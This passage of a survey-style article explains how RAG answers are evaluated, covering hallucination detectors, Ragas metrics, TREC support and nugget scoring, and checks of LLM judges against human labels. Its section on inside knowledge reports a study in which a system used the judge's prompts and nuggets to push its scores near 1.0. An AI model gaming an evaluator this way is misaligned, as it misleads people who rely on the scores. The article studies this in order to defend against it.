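| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.81 / 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.99 / 0.80 |
| One prompt to GPT-4o mini | 0.86 / 0.63 / 0.73 | not reported |
| Vectara's HHEM | 1.00 / 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.61 / 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect (small trained model) | 0.92 / 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.91 / 0.55 / 0.68 |

The two trained models are rarely wrong when they flag an answer, but on the 408 answers they miss about three quarters of the faulty ones. The paper presents the gap between 0.42 and 0.78 as its main result, but most of that gap comes from using a language model as the judge, since a single prompt reaches 0.73. Splitting the answer into claims helps more with locating the error. On overlap between the marked text and the human marks, RT4CHART scores 0.40 and the single prompt 0.08. Locating errors this precisely takes many checks.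 Five claims and three sections of context require 15 checks, plus five more against the whole context.

The relabelled set may also favour detectors of this type. Yu and colleagues used a language model to find the 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed those. They checked only 70 of the remaining answers and found over 98 percent of the labels correct, so most errors that both the original annotators and the model missed would still be there.

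Low recall also matters for public rankings. Vectara uses a commercial version of HHEM to measure how often language models add unsupported content to summaries. Each summary is scored from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In late 2025, on a new set of more than 7,700 articles, the measured rate was 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 13.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and over 10 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If HHEM misses as large a share of hallucinations on these articles as it did in Yu and colleagues' tests, the true rates are considerably higher.

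*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a method that rewrites faulty answers, and uses several automatic judges to count the errors that remain. The judges agreed poorly with each other and gave substantially different estimates of how much the rewriting had helped. The detector that chose which answers to rewrite also missed 203 answers that people had marked as faulty.

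In agentic RAG, an evaluator can also check each intermediate step. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether the model's reasoning after each search properly used the search results. On questions that need several facts, the best agent they tested did so in only 59 percent of cases. They also checked whether each search query followed from the reasoning before it, once with an entailment model and once with an LLM judge. For one agent, the judge accepted 81 percent of the queries and the entailment model accepted 58 percent. Strict entailment is a poor test for this step because a sensible query often doesn't follow strictly from the reasoning before it.

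### Sentences and citations at TREC

In TREC's RAG track, answers consist of sentences that cite passages, and the organisers check each sentence against a passage it cites. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences. If System B cites P3 for its rule and nothing for the deposit, its weighted precision is 1/1 = 1.0 and its weighted recall is 1/2 = 0.5. If it cites P3 for both sentences, both scores are 1/2 = 0.5.

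*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 submissions and 36 questions. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget only covered grading the first. NIST's assessors graded almost 11,000 pairs of sentences and cited passages. They graded from scratch for 22 questions, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's grade and could change it.

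The assessors gave the same grade as GPT-4o for 56 percent of the pairs when they worked from scratch, and for 72 percent when they could see its grade. The increase doesn't prove that the model was right, because people tend to accept a grade they are shown, and the two conditions used different questions.

The assessors were much stricter than GPT-4o. In the from-scratch group, they found no support in 35 percent of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18 percent and often chose partial support instead. The two agreed more closely on the rankings of the submissions than on individual grades, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79. At that level they could still order up to about one pair of submissions in ten differently, and τ is below the 0.9 that Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest for replacing human relevance labels.

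To check who was right, another person regraded 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessors had disagreed. In the from-scratch group, the new assessor agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original assessor 31 percent. Some of the disagreement is therefore human error, though one extra reader isn't enough to show how much. Llama 3.1 405B also mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but that may be because two language models given the same prompt share the same biases.

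GPT-4o and the assessors made different mistakes. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also rated passages as partial support when they only shared the sentence's theme. The assessors overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained no support for it, perhaps because they already knew the fact. In one case, the assessor accepted a sentence saying that Taylor Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after another breakup. The cited passage didn't support this, and GPT-4o correctly rejected the sentence.

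In 2025 the track used GPT-OSS 120B as its judge and compared it with NIST's assessors on 17 longer requests. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for the assessors when ranking whole submissions. The top five submissions were the same with both, and so was the first-placed one. There were large differences further down. One submission ranked 17th by weighted recall with the assessors, scoring 0.48, but sixth with the model, scoring 0.79. The model's scores were higher almost throughout, so a comparison should never mix human and model scores.

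A system can get a high support score by saying very little. The winner, a submission called "no-llm-refined", had a weighted recall of 0.84 based on the assessors' judgments. But on a separate test of how much essential information the answers contained, it came last of the 20 submissions that people scored, with 0.06. The submission that came first on that test, with 0.39, had a weighted recall of only 0.36.

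### Claims that need more than one passage

The customer whose letter came five weeks ago needs an answer that combines two passages. Suppose a system writes, "Free cancelling ends 30 days after the notice, and from then on it costs 15 euros for each month left," and cites P3 and P2 in that order. The passages support every part of this answer, but its score depends on how the evaluation method combines them. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) compares Ragas with two other methods, ALCE and ARGUE, and TREC's method can also be compared with these.

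| Method | What it compares | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Each claim with the whole context | 2 of 2 claims |
| ALCE | The sentence with all its cited passages together | Supported |
| ARGUE | The sentence with each cited passage separately | Not supported |
| TREC | The sentence with the first cited passage | Partial support, 0.5 |

Martin and colleagues argue that checking whole sentences for support penalises sentences with several claims, even when most of the claims are supported. This favours unnatural text made of short sentences with one claim each. Martin and colleagues propose checking each claim against the passages that its sentence cites.

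A checker that verifies individual claims can still make mistakes if it reads the context in pieces. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the context limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users with verified identity, and a third gives the seven days. A judge that reads two neighbouring sentences at a time never sees all three together, so it finds no support for the claim. It accepts the claim when it reads the full context.

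This is why RT4CHART makes a second check against the whole context, but the measured benefit differed from the one in the example. On the 408 answers, the second check raised recall from 0.66 to 0.72 and barely changed precision, so it mainly caught more faulty answers and did little to clear good ones. On the larger set, F1 was 0.845 with or without it.

### Refusals, outdated pages and facts from memory

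System A's retriever never found P3, so the best answer its generator could have written is "I can't find a rule about price rises." That sentence makes no claim about the firm's rules, so the formula becomes 0/0. Langfuse advises against counting such statements as claims, because otherwise the judge penalises honest behaviour. Scoring refusals 1.0 rewards a system for not answering, while scoring them 0 rewards guessing. TREC's method gives them 0, since it treats every sentence without a citation as unsupported.

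Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports an answer rate next to it, so readers can see whether a model got a low hallucination rate by refusing the hard articles. Its list of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95 percent of the time. The broadband firm could also leave refusals out of its faithfulness scores and report an answer rate next to them.

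Outdated pages are a more serious problem because the score doesn't reveal them. Suppose the firm raises its cancellation fee to 20 euros but leaves the old P2 in the index. A generator that repeats the old fee of 15 euros scores 1.0, and one that gives the new fee scores 0 for that claim. If the retriever returns both versions, the outcome depends on the tool. A judge that checks only whether the claim follows from the context may accept either fee. In the first stage of RT4CHART, a contradiction in any section outweighs support elsewhere, so both fees would fail, and the final verdict depends on the second check. The firm has to keep its pages up to date by other means, since faithfulness is scored as if the retrieved passages were true.

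Conversely, a true statement is by definition unsupported if the context doesn't contain it. For example, the firm may refund deposits in five working days, and the generator may have learned this from an old copy of the website in its training data. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness with the example of subscription plans, whose details vary from one to another and change over time, so an answer from memory could be out of date.

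Judges often get this distinction wrong. FaithBench's annotators labelled summaries "benign" when the added information was true but absent from the article. When Tamber and colleagues asked FaithJudge to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it recognised only 10 of the 84 benign ones, calling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. Their main accuracy figures leave out benign cases, so they don't show how a detector would treat the deposit promise if it were true.

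*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) gives models data to analyse, including companies' annual reports and medical records, and separately counts findings that are true but don't follow from the data. On average, these made up 4.08 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's findings and 0.95 percent of GPT-5.2's. Most models had none. Claude's rate was highest on the medical records, at 6.15 percent, and lowest on a set that combines readings from wearable devices with psychological surveys, at 1.11 percent, possibly because memorised facts are of little use there. Vectara's figure of over 10 percent for the same Claude model isn't comparable, because it comes from summaries and includes false additions as well as true ones.

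## Scoring whether the answer is relevant, correct and complete

System A's answer to the broadband customer is faithful but wrong. To notice the mistake, an evaluator has to compare the answer with something other than the retrieved passages. Answer relevance metrics compare the answer with the question, correctness metrics compare it with a reference answer, and nugget scoring compares it with a list of facts a good answer should contain.

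### Guessing the question from the answer

Ragas calculates answer relevance backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that it could be a reply to, three by default. An embedding model then converts these questions and the user's real one into lists of numbers, and the score is the average cosine between them:

$$\text{Answer relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(E_{g_i}, E_o)$$

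Here $E_{g_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated question and $E_o$ is the embedding of the original. If an answer addresses the question, a reader should be able to guess the question from it. In the example on Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy*, the question is where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", the model can only generate questions about location, so the score falls. Unnecessary details should also lower the score, because they lead the model to generate questions the user didn't ask.

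Answer relevance doesn't measure whether the answer is true. From System A's answer, the model would probably generate something like "Can I cancel, and what does it cost?", which is nearly what the customer asked. From System B's answer, it might generate "How long can I cancel for free?" and "When do I get my deposit back?" System A would probably score higher. A firm that used only faithfulness and answer relevance would prefer System A's wrong answer on both metrics.

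The size of the score is also hard to interpret. In Ragas' example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place and the answer gives the exact date, yet the score is 0.917. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that some generated questions were trivial paraphrases or simply wrong, and criticizes the cosine for making the score depend on the choice of model. The firm can compare two versions of its system if it keeps both models fixed, but it can't use a pass mark from someone else's system.

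Es and colleagues tested how well the metric picks the better of two answers. They had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each of 50 questions about recent events. Two annotators then chose the more relevant answer, agreeing about 90 percent of the time. The metric's choice matched theirs 78 percent of the time. ChatGPT matched them 52 percent of the time when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and 40 percent when it chose between the two directly, which is worse than guessing. Because the worse answer was always an incomplete one, the test doesn't show how the metric scores off-topic answers. Rehman and colleagues found that their judge differed less from two annotators on answer relevance than on context precision.

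### When the system declines to answer

Answer relevance also needs a rule for refusals. A model could guess the customer's question from "I can't find a rule about price rises", so the formula might give that answer a high score. Ragas-style tools therefore have the model flag answers that commit to nothing. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, an independent implementation of the metric, sets the score to 0 if the model flags the answer every time it generates a question. As with faithfulness, scoring refusals 0 rewards a system for guessing an answer when it can't find one.

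Evaluators can avoid this by scoring refusals separately. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses 700 questions that the system can answer and 300 that it can't. The first score is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines, and the second is the share of answerable questions that it attempts. A system that refuses everything gets 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, whatever the mix of questions.

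The evaluator still has to decide what counts as declining. With ordinary RAG, the model Command A said that it didn't know on 69.7 percent of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5 did so on only 35.1 percent, and on most of the others it denied the question's premise. If denials count as declining too, the rates are 72.0 and 73.9 percent, but the difference between the two responses matters to the broadband customer. "I can't find a rule about price rises" is true, while "The firm has no special rule about price rises" is false and would cost the customer money.

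LLM judges can also have trouble recognising refusals. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, the judge agreed with human reviewers on whether the system had properly declined to answer in only 45 of 80 cases. A fixed rule agreed with them in 67, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. A firm that tells its generator to use a set phrase when it has no answer, as Rosenthal and colleagues did, can count refusals with a similarly simple rule.

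### Comparing the answer with a reference answer

Scoring correctness requires someone to write the right answer first. For the price rise question, that answer is "Yes. After a price rise you can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice."

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists exact match and F1 among the usual scores. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference, usually after removing differences in capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It suits questions with answers like "Paris" but gives both broadband systems 0. Token F1 gives credit for shared words:

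$$\text{Token F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared with the reference}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

The reference has 17 words. The table adds two further answers to those of Systems A and B.

| Answer | Words | Shared | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (wrong) | 13 | 4 | 0.27 |
| System B (right, with an invented promise) | 18 | 10 | 0.57 |
| "It's free for 30 days." (right but brief) | 5 | 3 | 0.27 |
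| The reference with 60 days instead of 30 (wrong) | 17 | 16 | 0.94 |

Token F1 ranks System B above System A, but it gives the brief correct answer the same score as System A's wrong answer. The highest-scoring answer would make the customer miss the deadline.

Comparing claims solves much of this problem. A language model splits both the answer and the reference into claims and checks each one against the other text:

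$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the reference supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{claims in the reference that the answer supports}}{\text{all claims in the reference}}$$

RAGChecker, an open-source evaluation tool, scores whole answers by precision and recall, and Ragas offers a similar metric called factual correctness. System A makes two claims, that the customer can cancel and that cancelling costs 15 euros for each month left. The reference supports only the first, so precision is 1/2. The answer contains neither of the reference's two claims, so recall is 0/2. System B has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/2.

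System B loses precision because the reference doesn't mention the deposit, and it loses the same amount even if the firm does refund deposits in five working days. A reference writer can't anticipate every true statement a system might add, so low recall is stronger evidence of a bad answer than low precision. As with faithfulness, the scores also depend on how finely the model splits the texts, and Ragas' metric has settings for this.

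Ragas' older metric, answer correctness, is a weighted average of two scores. By default, the correctness of the claims counts for 75 percent, and the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference answer counts for 25 percent. A wrong answer about cancellation fees is on the same subject as the right one, so their embeddings will be similar. If the similarity is 0.8, an answer in which every claim is wrong would still score 0.2.

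The telecom study found the reverse of System A's problem. Its generator had been adapted to telecom material and sometimes answered from its own knowledge, which lowered faithfulness but raised factual correctness. In Ros and colleagues' Khmer test, the two scores differed in the opposite direction.

The cheapest option is to ask an LLM judge for one verdict. The answer accuracy metric in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* has a judge compare the answer with the reference and rate it 0 if it is wrong, 2 if it partly matches or 4 if it matches exactly. A second prompt swaps the two texts, which should reduce any bias toward one position, and the program averages the two ratings and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. System A should get 0. System B might get a 4 from one prompt and a 2 from the other, for a score of 0.75. This takes two calls to the model, compared with three for answer correctness,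 and uses far less text. But the judge gives no reason for its rating, so the firm wouldn't learn that the deposit caused the lower score.

### Nuggets

A single reference answer works less well for broad questions, which have many good answers with different wording and emphasis. Nugget scoring replaces it with a list of short facts. TREC introduced the method in 2003 for definition questions. Assessors read the relevant documents, wrote down the facts that a good answer should contain, and checked each system's answer for each fact.

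In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe how they automated this work for TREC's 2024 RAG track:

1. They collect the passages that an assessor, or the automatic judge UMBRELA, graded as at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets of one to 12 words each, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o marks each nugget as vital or useful (the track's word is "okay"). A vital nugget has to be in any good answer. The program keeps the top 20.
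4. For each system's answer, GPT-4o decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.
5. The program calculates the score.

$$\text{Strict vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

Under strict scoring, partial support earns no credit. For the broadband customer, the two vital nuggets are that cancelling after a price rise is free and that the customer must cancel within 30 days of the notice. System A scores 0/2 and System B scores 2/2. The fee for cancelling after the deadline might be a useful nugget, but it wouldn't affect either score.

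Nugget recall is the first metric in the example that clearly separates the two systems without a full-sentence reference answer. It doesn't penalize System B's deposit promise, though, because it only counts the nuggets an answer contains. An answer could even state the right rule, contradict it in the next sentence and still score 2/2. Pradeep and colleagues stress that nugget recall measures one aspect of quality, and that citations and fluency need other tests. TREC limits answers to 400 words, so a system can't score well by including everything it found.

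The choice of vital nuggets has a large effect on the score. One question from 2024 asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The paper's five sample nuggets from the automatic list include four vital ones. GPT-4o rated one answer as fully supporting two of these, that rulers captured and sold slaves and that their involvement was crucial. It found partial support for the exchange of slaves for firearms and none for wars to capture more slaves, so the answer scores 2/4 on these vital nuggets. The five sample nuggets from the list edited by human assessors include only one vital nugget, that rulers sold slaves to European traders. The same answer contains this nugget but none of the other four, such as the sale of criminals and debtors, so it scores 1/1 on vital nuggets and 1/5 on all of them.

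### How well automatic nuggets reproduce human rankings

NIST's assessors wrote nuggets from scratch for 20 of the 2024 questions, which took about two and a half hours per question. For another 36, they edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. They then checked 45 submissions against the nuggets by hand. Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from the fully automatic method.

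| What the assessors did | Questions | Kendall's τ with the automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the model's nuggets and checked the answers | 36 | 0.887 |
| Wrote the nuggets and checked the answers | 20 | 0.727 |

A τ of 0.727 means that the two methods rank roughly one in seven pairs of submissions in opposite orders. Part of the gap between the rows comes from the number of questions, since τ fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of the 36. The model's draft may explain some of the rest, since assessors who edit a draft tend to stay close to it.

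On single questions the agreement was much lower, with an average τ between 0.36 and 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method is inadequate for finding out what went wrong with an individual answer. When people kept control of the nuggets and the model only checked the answers, the average τ within single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662 for the edited nuggets. This division of labour would suit the broadband firm, because people write the nuggets for each question only once, but the answers need checking again every time the system changes.

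*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes nuggets as questions with accepted answers. One document might give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. If nuggets were statements, these could become two nuggets, and an answer that gave the height would get credit twice or lose half the credit for naming only one unit. A question about the height makes them one nugget with two accepted answers. The method has a language model summarise each document and write one to six question-and-answer pairs, then merges questions that mean the same and keeps the 20 most important.

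They tested the method on two TREC tasks in which systems write reports from documents in several languages. Rankings based on these nuggets had a τ of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written nuggets. When people had also checked the reports by hand, τ fell to 0.505, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems came out in a different order. The second comparison is the fairer test of full automation, because only the source of the nuggets differed in the first.

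### The 2025 RAG track

TREC's RAG track is the largest public test of these methods with human assessors. In 2024 it used 301 questions from Bing's search logs. For 2025 the organisers switched to 105 longer requests, which language models wrote from clusters of related search queries. One request, about sport and society, was based partly on the query "Are professional athletes overpaid?"

The track had four tasks, and Upadhyay and colleagues count 158 submissions across them.

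| Task | What a team submits | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A ranked list of 100 passages | 46 |
| Generation only | An answer written from passages that the organisers supply | 25 |
| Full RAG | An answer written from passages that the team retrieves itself | 51 |
| Relevance labels | Grades for passages, in place of human ones | 36 |

Besides grading passages and checking citations, the organisers scored the answers with nuggets. Four language models drafted nuggets from the relevant passages, GPT-4.1 merged the drafts, and NIST's assessors edited the result.

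New in 2025 was a second score that connects the nuggets to the sub-questions of each request. Assessors assign every nugget to a sub-question and create a new one if none fits. An answer covers a sub-question if it fully supports at least one of its nuggets, vital or not. The organisers give an example with five nuggets for the sport request:

| Nugget | Vital | Sub-question | Support in the answer |
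|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | yes | Athletes' pay | Full |
| International events foster national pride | yes | Culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | yes | Business | Partial |
| Sport fosters social cohesion and identity | no | Impact on society | Full |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | no | Business | None |

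The answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets, so its strict vital recall is 0.33. It covers two of the four sub-questions, so its coverage is 0.5. A high coverage score is easier to get because one fact is enough to cover a sub-question, and that fact doesn't have to be vital.

Assessors had time to score 20 submissions on 22 requests. The best, from a team at RMIT University, had a strict vital recall of 0.39 and a coverage of 0.70, so its answers touched on most parts of a request but fully stated fewer than two fifths of the facts that the assessors considered essential. The word limit may explain some of the missing facts. The median recall was about 0.25. The two scores can also rank systems quite differently. The submission with the third-highest recall, 0.33, came ninth on coverage, with 0.55, because it gave more of the important facts about fewer parts of the request.

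The best generation-only submission came seventh with a score of 0.29, so the top six had all retrieved their own passages. Better retrieval may not be why they scored higher, since they also used different generators.

When GPT-4.1 checked the answers against the same edited nuggets, all 20 submissions scored higher than they had with the assessors, and the average rose from 0.25 to 0.34. But in 2024, GPT-4o found full support for only 27 percent of the edited nuggets, compared with 36 percent for the assessors, mostly because it often chose partial support instead. A firm that changes its judge model can therefore see its scores move by a third even if its system stays the same.

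GPT-4.1 and the assessors agreed more closely on rankings than on scores. By the published figures, they ordered 14 of the 190 pairs of submissions differently, including the top two. Each automated step adds errors. Upadhyay and colleagues found that strict vital recall matched the human scores best when the model only checked the answers, less well when it also wrote the nuggets, and worst when it also chose the relevant passages.

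### Gains from knowing the evaluation

All of these results assume that developers built their systems without knowing what the evaluator would look for. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when they do know.

Crucible is a RAG system that writes its own list of nuggets, looks for sentences in the retrieved documents that answer them, and assembles those sentences into a report with citations. It was tested on 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task with documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Assessors wrote all of the task's nuggets without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, an automatic version of the ARGUE method for checking reports, running on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Crucible used for writing.

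The researchers then gave Crucible different kinds of inside knowledge.

| What Crucible knew | Effect on the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations | Share of citations that support their sentence rose by 18 to 20 percent |
| The judge's prompt for finding nuggets | Nuggets per sentence rose by 11 to 140 percent, depending on report length |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose by 44 to 59 percent |
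| The nuggets and the prompts | All four scores reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

To use the prompts, Crucible ran the judge's checks on each candidate sentence and deleted the sentences that failed. This usually lowered nugget recall, since it only removed text. Knowing the nuggets helped far more because Crucible could search for exactly the facts the assessors wanted.

Knowing the general design of an evaluation also seemed to help. Crucible beat Ginger, a similar system that other researchers built for a different test, by 16 to 100 percent, depending on the metric. This is weaker evidence because the two systems differ in other ways besides what their developers knew about the evaluation.

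A near-perfect score in this experiment is partly valid, because a report that contains every fact the assessors wanted is probably a good report on that request. But Crucible could write it only because it had the list of those facts, so the score doesn't measure how well it would answer the next request. Filtering the citations may bring a real improvement. Dietz and colleagues read two versions of one report and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the citations more in the version that used inside knowledge. One report is far too small a sample to separate real gains from false ones, and nobody scored the rest by hand.

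Results from TREC 2025 show that the automatic judge could barely tell systems apart. In a task that used Auto-ARGUE, the researchers' filtered systems all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on citation support. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, their methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the human assessors' scores varied much more than the automatic judge's.

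This can happen without cheating. Crucible had no access to the assessors' nuggets, but for a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it wrote a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and the assessors' list contained the same question. Such matches are more likely when a language model drafts the nuggets, as in the 2024 and 2025 RAG tracks, because a contestant's model may draft similar ones. Developers can also read the prompts, which TREC's organisers publish in their papers.

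Publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat the evaluation and find its faults. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing test collections through platforms that run blinded evaluations, so that developers can get scores without seeing the nuggets. Using unrelated models is another defence against unfair advantage. Li and colleagues tested Crucible against nuggets that their own method had drawn from the documents. They report that it gained no unfair advantage when the nuggets and the system's text came from different model families, Claude and Llama.

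A high score on a public metric such as Ragas' is weak evidence if the developer tuned the system with the same metric, so a buyer should ask whether that happened. At the broadband firm, the person who writes the nuggets shouldn't show them to whoever writes the generator's prompt. A prompt that tells the generator to always mention the 30 days would raise the score on the price rise question but wouldn't help customers who ask about something else.

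## Checking an LLM judge against human judgments

A judge that agrees with people on TREC's answers may not agree with them on a broadband company's. Its errors depend on the documents, the language, the prompt and the kinds of mistakes the generator makes, so the firm has to check it on answers from its own system. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a rubric, which says what each score means.
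2. Have two people label the same sample of answers separately.
3. Measure how often the two people agree. If they often disagree, rewrite the rubric and label a new sample.
4. Run the judge on the sample and measure how well it agrees with the people.
5. Run the judge on all the other answers, and correct its average score for the errors it made on the sample.

### Writing the rubric and labelling the answers

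Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, followed the first four steps at the telecoms company Orange. The system under test answers questions in French about the company's offers and customer relations, using 479 documents and GPT-3.5. Employees wrote 96 questions, and one of them asks, much like the broadband customer, whether someone who cancels because of a price rise has to pay fees. Two employees then scored the system's answers on this scale:

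| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but leaves out something useful or adds too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct with small errors, or "I don't know" although the reference answer has the information |
| 2 | Factually wrong |
| 1 | Off topic |

System A's answer gets a 2 for the wrong fee. System B's score depends on whether the firm refunds deposits in five working days, as the answer promises. If it does, the promise is unnecessary detail and the answer gets a 4. If it doesn't, the promise is an error and the answer gets a 3. The rubric has no rule for when a rater can't tell, so two careful raters could disagree. The broadband firm should add one, for example that any statement its pages don't support counts as an error.

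A single scale also ranks different kinds of failure against each other. This scale ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer, which suits a firm whose customers lose money on wrong answers. But it also ranks a wrong answer above an off-topic one, even though reading the shop's opening hours would harm the broadband customer less than believing the fee System A gave.

Yes-or-no questions about one thing at a time avoid this problem. In the ragR study, Rehman and colleagues gave both annotators a written protocol with a separate question for each metric. For faithfulness, the annotators judged whether the context supported each claim, accepting paraphrases but not outside knowledge. They couldn't search the web, use AI tools, discuss their labels or see the judge's verdicts.

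Claims are slow to label, however. Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, tested an assistant that an investment fund uses to search a company's documents before buying the company. They labelled whole sentences because splitting answers into claims was very laborious for people, and language models missed about half of the claims. Their prompt asked the judge to decide whether the cited sources supported a sentence, but mistakenly allowed it to use its knowledge of the world when the information was ambiguous. A judge that followed this instruction could accept a true statement that the sources don't support.

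As with TREC's support grades, annotators who see the judge's verdict first tend to accept it. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), annotators saw each answer, the reference answer and the judge's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was right. They agreed with the judge on 95.8 percent of verdicts and with each other on 93.7 percent. Both figures would probably have been lower if the annotators had graded the answers without seeing the judge's verdict. In Martinon and colleagues' study, one annotator reviewed another's labels and a third settled disputes. This may produce better labels, but it doesn't measure how often people agree when they label independently.

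Only some answers need labels from more than one annotator. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of question answering over intelligence reports, three annotators all labelled the same 100 items and then about 50 more each, for a total of 250. The shared items made it possible to measure how often the annotators agreed, and the rest provided more labels for checking judges. The best judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with two of the annotators 80 and 75 percent of the time, but with the third, who was stricter, only 63 percent of the time.

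GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers by overall quality had a correlation of up to 0.43 with a person's, and the highest correlation between two people was 0.42. The judge was therefore about as good as another annotator, but that is easy to achieve when people rank the answers so differently. A firm in this position would do better to fix its rubric than to look for a better judge.

The firm also needs to use separate sets of answers to improve the judge's prompt and to check the judge. Otherwise the prompt may fit the answers in the sample and do worse on the rest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that popular tools for building judges rarely keep the two sets apart.

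### When high agreement hides missed errors

If most answers are good, a judge can agree with people almost all the time and still miss nearly every bad one. Suppose two people agree that five of 100 claims are unsupported, and a judge flags five different claims. The judge agrees with them on 90 claims, although it found none of the errors. Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Raters who each flagged 5 percent of the claims at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so κ is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

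Rehman and colleagues' results for faithfulness look much like this example.

| Document | Claims | Two people: agreement, κ | Judge and people: agreement, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95%, 0.60 | 90%, 0.26 |
| Policy brief on social media | 175 | 95%, 0.62 | 93%, −0.01 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 77 | 96%, 0.75 | 90%, 0.30 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong, based on the percentages and on Gwet's AC1, a measure that assumes little chance agreement when one label dominates. AC1 was between 0.89 and 0.93 for their judge, but it would also be 0.89 for the hypothetical judge that found none of the five errors. A high AC1 is therefore little evidence that a judge can find an invented promise like System B's. They acknowledge that the judge and the people seldom flagged the same claims.

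The judge's average scores were closer to people's than its individual verdicts were. On the policy brief, its average faithfulness score was 0.98 and people's was 0.95. It could therefore be useful for tracking the system's average from month to month, but it isn't reliable enough to pick out bad answers for correction.

A low κ doesn't always mean that raters disagree much. For *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from a working RAG system from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78, but Krippendorff's α, which is similar to κ but allows more than two raters, was only 0.01. Almost every answer got a 4 or a 5, so the raters had few real differences to agree on.

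The remedy in both cases is to label more bad answers. Rehman and colleagues asked only answerable questions, so the system seldom went wrong. The broadband firm could add questions that its pages don't answer, or remove P3 from the index and ask about price rises. It could then measure what share of the bad answers the judge catches and what share of the good ones it wrongly rejects. The firm would still need a random sample to estimate how often the system fails in normal use.

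### When scores are continuous

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, checked Ragas' faithfulness score, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Two experts scored 50 answers on the same scale without seeing each other's scores or those of the judge, GPT-5.1. The paper's main measure was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

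| | Human 1 and Human 2 | Human 1 and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% |
| Average difference | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| κ, if 0.5 is the pass mark | 0.93 | 0.92 |

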